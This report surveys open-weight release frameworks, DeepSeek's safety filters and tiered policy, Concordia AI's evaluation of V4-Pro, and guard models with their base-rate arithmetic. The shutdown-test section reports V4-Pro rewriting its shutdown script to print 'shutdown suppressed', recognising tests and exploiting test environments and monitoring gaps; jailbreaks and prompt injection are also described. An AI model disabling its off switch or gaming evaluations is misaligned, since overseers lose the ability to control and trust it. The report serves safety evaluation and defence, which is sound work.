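Other groups have also tried to match models to kinds of release. DeepSeek's tiers, for example, run from L1 to L3. *Beyond the Binary*, by the three researchers who criticised the moving target, proposes that developers publish most models openly but restrict those that exceed a safety threshold. If a restricted model has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it under security rules like those for medical databases such as UK Biobank, or experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. Developers should keep a model private if they can't release it safely at all.

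The evidence would be a safety case, which consists of a precise claim about safety, supporting data, and an argument connecting the two. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, but *Beyond the Binary* gives no numbers for them. A single leaked download would turn the middle tier's restricted access into an open release, a weakness that a sandbox avoids.

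The other proposal comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Like OpenAI, they judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do. One professional team could remove the safeguards and republish the model for people with no technical skill, so an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

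| Decision | *Beyond the Binary* | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Credible evidence, such as a safety case, that the developer can manage the risks | Green: remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously altered versions |
| Restrict access | The model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific benefit; users prove their credentials | Yellow: risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take specific precautions |
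| Don't publish | The developer cannot show that release would be safe | Red: the model crosses a fixed "red line", such as one for biological threats |

Tse and colleagues want developers to place a model in a zone by simulating tampering, giving auditors full access to the weights, and comparing the model with existing tools and closed models. They also want developers to test again after any material change, such as new training data or a different form of release. The final judgement is based on the model's capability, its likely users and the settings they will run it in, weighed against society's ability to withstand the harm. Like Thinking Machines, they would allow a model to be released once defences have improved enough, and they offer no formula for deciding when that has happened.

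They also vary scrutiny with a model's distance from the closed frontier. A model ahead of the closed ones would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level would get standardised tests, and one well below it a simplified evaluation. Like Moonshot's rule, this standard loosens as closed models improve. The red lines are a partial safeguard because they don't move with the competition, but a simplified evaluation might not detect that a model had crossed one. Tse and colleagues recognise that small risks compound over successive releases, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

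Inkling would probably count as well below the frontier, and Thinking Machines did more than a simplified evaluation requires, with four outside testers and a fine-tuning study. *Beyond the Binary* would probably allow the release too, but a safety case needs supporting data, and Thinking Machines has published only its conclusions on weapons and hacking.

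## DeepSeek: service guardrails and a policy for releasing weights

DeepSeek applies filters to the models it serves through its website and API, but people who download the weights get the model without them. In 2025 DeepSeek measured the filters' effect on its R1 model, and in 2026 it paid an outside organisation to test a later model, V4-Pro, with and without them. In December 2026 it published a policy under which it approves a hosted service and a release of weights separately.

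### Where safety came into R1's training

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature that September, describes the model's training. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

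DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the pretrained model V3 Base. DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised examples and used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and replies that followed a set format. No part of the reward concerned harm. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

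To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, supervised training on a wider mix of material, and a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as good reasoning. Most of R1's safety tuning therefore came at the end. DeepSeek also published R1-Zero's weights, so anyone who wanted a strong reasoning model without trained refusals could download one instead of tampering with R1.

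Guo and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable, and that users can weaken its protections by fine-tuning it.

### How the service screens a conversation

On its own service, DeepSeek adds what it calls a risk-control system. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often come up in safety-related conversations. If any match, it sends the message, R1's reply and 11 safety standards to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models. V3 writes a short analysis and lists the number of each standard the reply breaks, or −1 if it breaks none. The system then decides whether to withdraw the exchange.

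The standards forbid advice on crimes such as hacking and drug manufacture, encouragement of self-harm, invented personal data and false medical advice. They also require V3 to watch for role-play and leading questions that might have manipulated R1, and require replies to comply with local laws and policies.

The two steps balance cost and accuracy, much as the keyword screen and classifier do in the Deep Ignorance experiment. Sending every conversation to V3 would be expensive, but keywords alone would be imprecise. A hospital technician's question about ransomware would probably match the list, and so would an extortionist's. V3 can review both conversations in full and withdraw only the extortionist's.

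However, V3 never reviews a harmful request that contains none of the listed words. The check also comes after the reply, so a user may have read some of the text before the system withdraws it.

None of this is in R1's weights. DeepSeek published the prompt it gives to V3 and recommended that anyone offering R1 as a service build a similar system, with standards suited to their own users. Following this advice means running a second model, which someone using R1 on a private machine has little reason to do.

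### R1's scores with and without the filters

DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on six public safety tests. The effect of the filters is visible only on HarmBench, which covers several kinds of harmful requests, including requests for copyrighted text. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Model and what the graders read | HarmBench, no filters | HarmBench, with filters | Average of six tests, no filters | Average of six tests, with filters |
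|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, reasoning and answer | 35.0% | 89.3% | 85.9% | 95.0% |
| R1, answer only | 58.0% | 96.3% | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 96.0% | 91.5% | 96.3% |

Without filters, R1 gave unsafe replies to almost two-thirds of the HarmBench requests when graders counted its reasoning. When they counted only the final answer, the share of safe replies rose by 23 percentage points, so R1 often wrote unsafe material while reasoning and then left it out of its answer. Users who run their own copy of R1 or gpt-oss can read all of the model's reasoning.

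The averages may understate the filters' effect. DeepSeek gives a single score for each of the other five tests and uses it in both averages, so the whole drop from 95.0% to 85.9% comes from HarmBench.

Guo and colleagues conclude that R1's built-in safety is "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that the risk-control system raises it to "superior". But GPT-4o scored 72.7% on HarmBench, more than twice what R1 scored without filters. DeepSeek treats other companies' scores as measuring the model and its filters together, so part of that gap may be due to OpenAI's filters.

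DeepSeek attributes R1's 65% failure rate on HarmBench mainly to copyright, since the model would write out song lyrics on request. That would make the score less alarming, because reproducing lyrics is much less serious than helping with a weapon. But copyright is only one of four areas that HarmBench covers, so it probably doesn't account for such a high rate.

The high scores with filters also call for caution because DeepSeek counted every automatic block as a safe reply. A filter that blocked everything would get full marks on a set of harmful requests. HarmBench can't measure how many harmless conversations the service withdraws.

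These tests all measure whether a model replies safely, not how much it could help a capable attacker. OpenAI had published its worst-case test of gpt-oss a month before the Nature paper. DeepSeek had reportedly assessed such frontier risks too but had not released the results, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

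### Concordia AI's evaluation of V4-Pro

A year later DeepSeek took a more open approach and commissioned Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation that helped write the framework of green, yellow and red zones, to evaluate V4-Pro-0813. DeepSeek had published its weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence on 13 August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026). Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November, about 15 weeks after the weights, too late to affect the decision to release them, though it could still inform people already using the model.

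Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed on the fee in advance and had no right to review, change or veto the findings. On paper, these terms gave Concordia more independence than METR had when it reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss, because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), 16 test what the model can do, 13 test how it tends to behave, and 7 test how well it resists attacks. Concordia compared V4-Pro-0813 with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. It also checked whether the models might have seen test questions in training, and read logs for signs that a model had refused a task, cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

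| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Can help a user find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests; may make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but trails the best models on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
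| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it declines to persuade people on harmful topics much more often than before, but clearly less often than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long; sometimes interferes with being shut down |

In all five areas, V4-Pro-0813 was less capable of doing harm than the best open and closed models. It was also considerably safer than its predecessor. Le Monde Informatique adds that the biology results do not show that the model could help with every stage of making a weapon.

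When Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Turning on the service guardrails raised scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but the service was still vulnerable.

Concordia found that, with guardrails on, V4-Pro-0813 was at least as safe as comparable open models, but that it broke safety rules much more often without them. A customer of DeepSeek's API and a company that downloads the model could reasonably draw different conclusions from the report about whether the model is safe enough for them.

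Concordia's results without guardrails are a good guide to the behaviour a company should expect from an unmodified download, but they are closer to a minimum estimate of the risk from a version modified by a skilled attacker. Concordia tested the model through an API, with its safety tuning intact. It reports no attempt to fine-tune the refusals away or train the model in dangerous skills, both of which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

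### The shutdown test

In Concordia's most widely reported result, V4-Pro-0813 rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with guardrails.

In *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, Faisal (2026) describes a set-up in which the model worked on a task in an environment containing a script to switch it off once the task was done. In one run, the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

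Filters can affect this kind of behaviour because an agent sends its commands as text, and a host can inspect them before they run. R1's risk-control system would probably have missed many of these cases, since it checked only the user's message for keywords and the user had asked for ordinary work. DeepSeek's newer guardrails evidently prevented some of the rewriting, but the model was still not under reliable control, since it disabled its off switch in about one case in eight.

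The percentages are less precise than they look. Faisal notes that the public summary does not give the number of cases, the prompts or the permissions the model had. If each condition had 25 cases, the model would have rewritten the script ten times without guardrails and three times with them. The true rates could then plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59% without guardrails and from 4% to 30% with them. The guardrails would probably still have helped, but the size of the effect would be very uncertain.

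A larger problem is that V4-Pro often seemed to recognise the test. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the runs without guardrails, and Concordia AI warns that the shutdown results need careful interpretation for that reason. Recognising the test could distort the rate in either direction. A model might behave better under observation, or it might treat the script as part of a puzzle and get around it more readily than it would in real work. Concordia also noticed a tendency to look up answers or exploit flaws in the test environment, which suggests that V4-Pro sometimes pursues a result without much regard for the intended rules. It could therefore remove a shutdown script because the script was in the way, rather than to keep itself running.

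AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model was safer than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down. The group found that the model could also exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

Whatever the true rate of this behaviour, a company running V4-Pro as an agent can guard against it without a filter. It can keep the shutdown control on a separate system, or run the agent under an account that cannot edit the control. Jailbreaks have no equally simple remedy, because the company has to let users send text to the model.

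### What DeepSeek's policy covers

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. The summary focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*). The definition includes deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and self-replication, so it covers the behaviour in Concordia's shutdown test.

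Before releasing a model, DeepSeek will test it in each area and assess, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the intended channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The last question has different answers for a service and for downloadable weights, so DeepSeek will approve the two separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that a model cleared for the API will not automatically qualify for open release. DeepSeek will also run tests with the service guardrails off on any model it plans to publish. With V4-Pro, testing only the guarded service would have missed most of the script rewriting found in the shutdown tests.

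Testing without filters is less demanding than OpenAI's worst-case test because the model can still refuse requests. A model might score low on dangerous skills because it declines to answer, as the released gpt-oss did. DeepSeek could avoid this by adding malicious fine-tuning to its tests, particularly for models near the frontier.

DeepSeek will also estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk the release would add, and how much risk has built up over successive releases (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). Recording the cumulative risk is an improvement on considering only the risk each release adds.

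### The three tiers

DeepSeek assigns a model to a tier in each risk area by comparing it with both the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. It ignores overall rankings because a model with middling general scores could still be the most dangerous in one area.

| Tier | Position in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
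| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; approval from the ethics committee |

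The red lines come from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. In an earlier report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory treats a red line as a threshold that no model should cross, and a yellow line as an early warning. A red-line analysis assesses how close a model's remaining risk comes to a red line. Unlike the tiers, these thresholds don't depend on what other companies have released.

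### Placing a model with Kimi K3's cyber scores

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the open GLM-5.2 at 24% but far behind the top American models, which averaged 76.2%. It also scored between GLM-5.2 and the American models on the simulated network attack. If DeepSeek had applied these rules in July 2026 to a new model with the same hacking scores as K3, the model would therefore have been L2 for cyberattacks.

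That rating alone would send the release to the ethics committee, even if the model were L1 in the other three areas. The committee would then have to determine whether the model was safely short of a red line. British and American testers had concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. A DeepSeek model with the same ability would have crossed a red line set at autonomous attacks on any company network, but would have been well short of one set at attacks on well-defended networks. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, so outsiders cannot tell what the committee would have decided.

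By December, the same model would be L1, because two newer open models, K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's hacking test. A model at K3's level would no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, though it could attack the same networks as in July. DeepSeek could defend the lower classification on grounds of marginal risk.

The upper boundary is also hard to determine. If DeepSeek still counted Claude Mythos 5, which K3.1 Pro roughly matched in AISI's tests, among the leading closed models, a model like K3.1 Pro could be L3. If it counted only newer and stronger models, the same scores would make it L2. Whoever chooses the comparison models therefore has considerable influence over the tier.

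### What happens as rivals advance

The lower boundary moves whenever any company, including DeepSeek, publishes a stronger open model. Once the committee approved an L2 release, that model would become the new reference, and DeepSeek could treat a slightly weaker successor as L1. A competitor with laxer standards could raise the boundary much further. If it published a model that had crossed a red line for biological weapons, DeepSeek's models could come close to that level and still be L1.

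Red-line analysis is the policy's main protection against this kind of drift, but DeepSeek requires it only for L2 and L3. Requiring it for L1 models too would be more useful. The extra work would be small for a plainly harmless model, and the analysis would show when open models as a group had become too dangerous to serve as a baseline. DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk might reveal the same problem, but a record does not by itself stop a release.

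V4-Pro-0813 would apparently be L1 in every area, despite its weak resistance to jailbreaks and its behaviour in the shutdown test, because Concordia found it less capable of harm than the best open models in each one. 程 describes L1 in terms of risk, while *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes it in terms of capabilities, so it is unclear which DeepSeek compares. If it compares risk, a less capable model that is unusually willing to cause harm might move up a tier. If it compares only capability, the second of its three questions would not affect the tier, although the model would still have to pass a safety assessment.

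### Who checks the safety margin

The ethics committee oversees the policy and approves open releases from L2 up. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires a model's evaluators to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release, which should make it harder for a launch deadline to influence the test results.

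Still, the members work for the company whose release they are judging, and some come from teams that benefit from the release. DeepSeek will keep the documented safety margin for an L3 model in internal records and, according to ChinaTechNews, has not committed to publishing the full analysis. gpt-oss raised the same problem because OpenAI did not disclose its biology thresholds.

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card is meant to state which risks the company evaluated, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), and give the reasons for the release. A false statement on the card could damage the company, and researchers can download the weights and repeat the tests. For an L3 model, however, they would be repeating the tests after the release, when DeepSeek could no longer withdraw the model.

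An independent evaluation before publication would help more, and DeepSeek has already shown it can commission one on good terms. Concordia would be an obvious choice, though it helped write the red lines and has worked with Z.ai, one of DeepSeek's competitors. A second evaluator with full access to the safety-margin analysis would make the process more credible.

The policy itself does not oblige DeepSeek to do any of this either. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes the company describing it as an internal framework, which DeepSeek could presumably revise. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first hard case would be an L3 model that DeepSeek could offer profitably through its API but had long led users to expect as a download. DeepSeek would lose some goodwill by withholding the weights but could still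 earn money from the model, so this promise is easier to keep than a promise not to deploy at all.

### Safeguards that last after release

DeepSeek sensibly prefers safeguards that keep working after release, but few safeguards do. 程 describes three layers of protection. In training, DeepSeek will vet its data sources, clean and filter the pretraining text, and use supervised and reinforcement learning to make the model safer. It will add guardrails to its own service. With open weights, it will supply a model card, sometimes a technical report, and terms of use that cover the four risks.

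Of these, only the training measures change what a downloaded model does. But safety tuning is easy to undo, and ordinary data cleaning is no substitute for the targeted filtering of dangerous knowledge used in Deep Ignorance.

The terms of use offer even less protection. DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them for almost any purpose, so any restriction on misuse would have to come from a separate document. Even an enforceable ban would mainly deter companies with something to lose from a lawsuit.

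After a release, DeepSeek will follow news and research about its models and accept reports of problems through a public contact channel. This could alert it to a dangerous modified version or a new kind of jailbreak. DeepSeek could then change its own service, warn other hosts and improve its next model, but fixing the copies already in use would be up to the people running them.

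## Guard models: moderation added by whoever runs the model

A company that downloads an open-weight model such as V4-Pro has to supply its own filters. The usual tool is a guard model, a separate classifier that is normally smaller than the model it checks. Several guards are also free to download, including Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral.

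### One request through the chain

Suppose a hospital runs an open model on its own machines to assist its IT staff, and lets the model carry out simple tasks on the network. A technician pastes in suspicious code from an infected computer, asks what the code does, and tells the model to isolate that computer.

An input guard checks the message first. If the guard flags it as breaking the hospital's rules, the main model never receives it. The pasted code is a separate problem because a malicious program can contain text telling an AI system to ignore its instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 models are small classifiers that screen for it by labeling incoming text as benign or malicious.

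If the message passes, the main model starts to answer and an output guard checks the answer. If the guard waits for the complete reply, it has the full context, but the technician sees nothing until the guard has finished. It can instead check the text as the model produces it and stop a bad reply partway through, though the technician may already have read a sentence or two.

The assistant then proposes a command to disconnect the infected computer. Another guard can inspect the command before it runs, including which machine it names, since disconnecting the wrong one could disable a ward's monitors. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes TS-Guard, a guard trained for this job, and compares it with AGrail, in which an agent works through a checklist before approving each action. AGrail was much less accurate on general tasks and took about eight times as long per check as a guard model. These delays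 add up because an assistant may issue dozens of commands in one task.

The hospital may not want every check. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for Meta's current guard, input filtering catches unsafe content early, while output filtering lets the main model try to answer an unsafe request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations but also caused more refusals. The technician would probably be better off with an output check, because a guard is more likely to flag a message full of malware than a sensible explanation of it. A deployer can coordinate several guards around an agent with LlamaFirewall, another Meta tool, according to SecurityWeek.

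### Llama Guard and fixed categories

When Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023, developers could already use moderation services built for online posts. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, objected that these services enforced fixed policies, that outsiders could not retrain them, and that none distinguished between a user asking for something and an AI system providing it. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about three-quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, which Meta's own specialists had labelled under six categories of harm. The guard's reply begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as a score.

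Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics card and accepts images as well as text. It checks for 14 categories of violation, mostly from a standard list by the industry group MLCommons. In Meta's own test of English replies, it caught 69% of violations and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless replies. In seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%.

A deployer who adopts these categories also adopts Meta's view of what counts as harm. One category covers specialised medical advice, which a hospital's clinical assistant would routinely give. Inan and colleagues designed the original guard so that deployers could drop or rewrite categories in its instructions. They trained it to follow such changes by removing a violated category from some examples and changing the correct answer to "safe". Still, a guard is likely to be less reliable the more its rules differ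 from those it was trained on.

### Qwen3Guard's middle label and streaming check

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba that labels content as safe, unsafe or "controversial". Content is controversial if its safety depends on context or policy. Deployers can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

People had labelled few examples as controversial, so the Qwen team trained pairs of models on half of the data to find more. The two models in each pair were trained with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged content more readily than the other. The team then ran both on the other half of the data and marked items as controversial where the two models gave different labels.

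The best mode depends on which rules the deployer wants to enforce. The report uses F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the share of harmful items that the guard flags) as 2PR/(P + R). On Aegis, a test with strict rules, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the more permissive ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

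A separate version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, classifies the safety of every token as the main model generates it. To train it, the Qwen team needed to find where each unsafe reply first became unsafe. They cut replies off at successive points and had several models continue from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and another model also classified the text so far as unsafe, the team marked that point as the start of the unsafe content.

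The streaming guard flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms. On 813 replies that people had marked up, its first flag fell in the right sentence about 86% of the time. Reasoning was harder to check because models write it in a loose, informal way. When a reply included reasoning, the guard caught the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. On ordinary classification tests, the streaming version scored only about two points lower than the version that reads complete replies. For a hospital that shows text as it appears, being able to interrupt a reply is worth the slightly lower score.

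### Guards that read the deployer's own policy

OpenAI's guard models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, come in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. A deployer gives the guard a written policy along with the text to classify, and the guard reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. The hospital could write that staff may ask for an analysis of malicious code but not for new malicious code, and could change that rule the same day without retraining the guard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says this approach suits new or subtle harms for which a deployer has few labelled examples. The reasoning also helps staff see why the guard blocked something. Only three of the 18 guards in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, explained their verdicts.

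OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model had to apply several policies at once. The larger guard got 46.3% of the items right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b. An item counted as right only if the model judged every policy correctly, so these scores understate accuracy on individual policies. A guard that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would score about 47%.

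OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. The smaller version fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, but has to write out its reasoning for each item it checks.

Shieldstral, which Mistral released on 4 August 2026, also accepts the deployer's own rules but skips the reasoning. The deployer writes a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the guard answers with a single token. If z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers, the safety score is

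s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

and the guard flags the text when s is above 0.5. A text for which "yes" is four times as likely as "no" scores 0.8. The hospital could raise the threshold to block less, or lower it to catch more.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the guard's adaptability to its 54.1 million training examples, of which 4.4 million were artificial. To make the artificial ones, the researchers had a language model rewrite harmless sentences so that they broke one rule but not a similar one, such as a rule on violence but not one on kidnapping. They then trained the guard to judge each sentence against both rules. On rules not included in its training, a version trained only on public data scored 61.1, and adding the artificial pairs raised the score to 84.4.

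Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its fine-tuning data and to moderate its Vibe product. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, also from 2026, is another small guard that can apply a deployer's rules.

| Guard | Parameters | Languages | Who writes the rules | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | English and seven others | Meta, in 14 categories | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
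| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 119 | Alibaba, in nine categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 21 or 117 billion | OpenAI tested 14, but only in chat | The deployer | Reasoning and a verdict |
| Shieldstral | 3.8 billion | 12 | The deployer | A score from 0 to 1 |

Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, compares the guards on the same tests. The table gives F1 scores for classifying users' prompts. The last two tests cover 17 and 28 languages.

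| Guard | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | PolyGuard | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 88.1 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 70.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.3 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.2 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 84.3 | 67.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 84.4 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 80.5 | 86.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74.3 | 51.0 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 43.9 |

Mistral made these measurements itself, but its ToxicChat scores for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Llama Guard 4 nearly match those reported by OpenAI and Alibaba, respectively. The comparison is unfair to Qwen3Guard because Mistral averaged the model's scores in strict and loose modes, while a deployer would choose the better mode. Alibaba reports that Qwen3Guard scores 82.8 on ToxicChat in loose mode, which is close to Shieldstral's score.

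Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both averaged 84.9 across all the text tests. The hospital could reasonably use Shieldstral to check every message, and gpt-oss-safeguard for difficult cases or for languages that Shieldstral handles badly.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how often a guard's flags will be right in ordinary use, where nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a deployer receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its guard flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The guard then flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are right.

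In general, if a share p of requests is harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, the second term in the denominator dominates even if f is low. The same guard would have an F1 score of 94 on a test where half the items are harmful, but only 15 on the deployer's real traffic.

The result is worse at Llama Guard 4's published rates of 69% detection and 11% false alarms. It would catch 690 of the 1,000 harmful items in the million and flag almost 110,000 harmless ones, so about 0.6% of its flags would be right. It would probably do better in practice, because test sets tend to include harmless examples that are hard to classify, and most messages to a hospital's assistant are easier.

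A second, slower check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it reads only the 10,890 flagged requests, about 1% of the traffic, and confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones. The deployer then blocks 810 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so 62% of the blocked requests are harmful. However, the second check also lets through 90 harmful requests that the first guard caught, and it doesn't check the 100 that the first guard missed.

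The deployer can catch some of these by making the first guard more sensitive. If it detects 98% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the slow check has to process five times as much.

| Set-up | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| The same guard, then a slow check | 810 | 190 | About 500 | 62% |
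| A more sensitive guard, then a slow check | 882 | 118 | About 2,500 | 26% |

The last arrangement catches nearly as many harmful requests as the single guard and raises a quarter as many false alarms. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out anything that might be relevant, and a reasoning model like gpt-oss-safeguard reviews it. In some of OpenAI's launches, this sort of reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

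The example assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless requests, the second helps less. If the second cleared only 70% of the first guard's false alarms instead of 95%, about 3,000 would remain and only 21% of blocks would be right. Pairing guards from different makers is therefore probably better than running two sizes of the same one.

A deployer also has to decide how to respond to a flag. Blocking a request is hard to justify when nine flags in ten are wrong, but asking the user to explain, or saving the conversation for a person to read later, burdens a harmless user much less.

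### Unfamiliar languages

Guards are less reliable in languages that were rare in their training data. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard, scored 93.9 on English prompts and 17.3 on Arabic ones. Newer guards have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Shieldstral scored 91.4 on English prompts, 77.9 on Arabic and 55.5 on Indonesian, which is not among its 12 supported languages. It scored 94.1 on Indonesian replies, so its performance also depends on whether it is checking prompts or replies.

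A long list of supported languages can mislead a deployer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that guards advertised as covering 17 or 119 languages rely substantially on machine translations of English safety data. Nearly half of Qwen3Guard's training data is in Chinese or English, and the Qwen team translated material into only 15 more languages. For most of its 119 languages, the guard has to rely mainly on the underlying language model's earlier training. Translations also carry over English speakers' ideas of what is offensive, and may miss insults or threats that only local speakers would recognise.

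*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of policies for African languages, found that high English scores, such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's score of above 97, did not carry over to languages with little training data. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how often a guard's verdict changed with the language, after subtracting the changes that a placebo edit also caused. For six guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average was 0.8% of verdicts in French and 3.2% in Amharic. Two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, showed no such effect, which suggests that a better underlying model can solve much of the problem.

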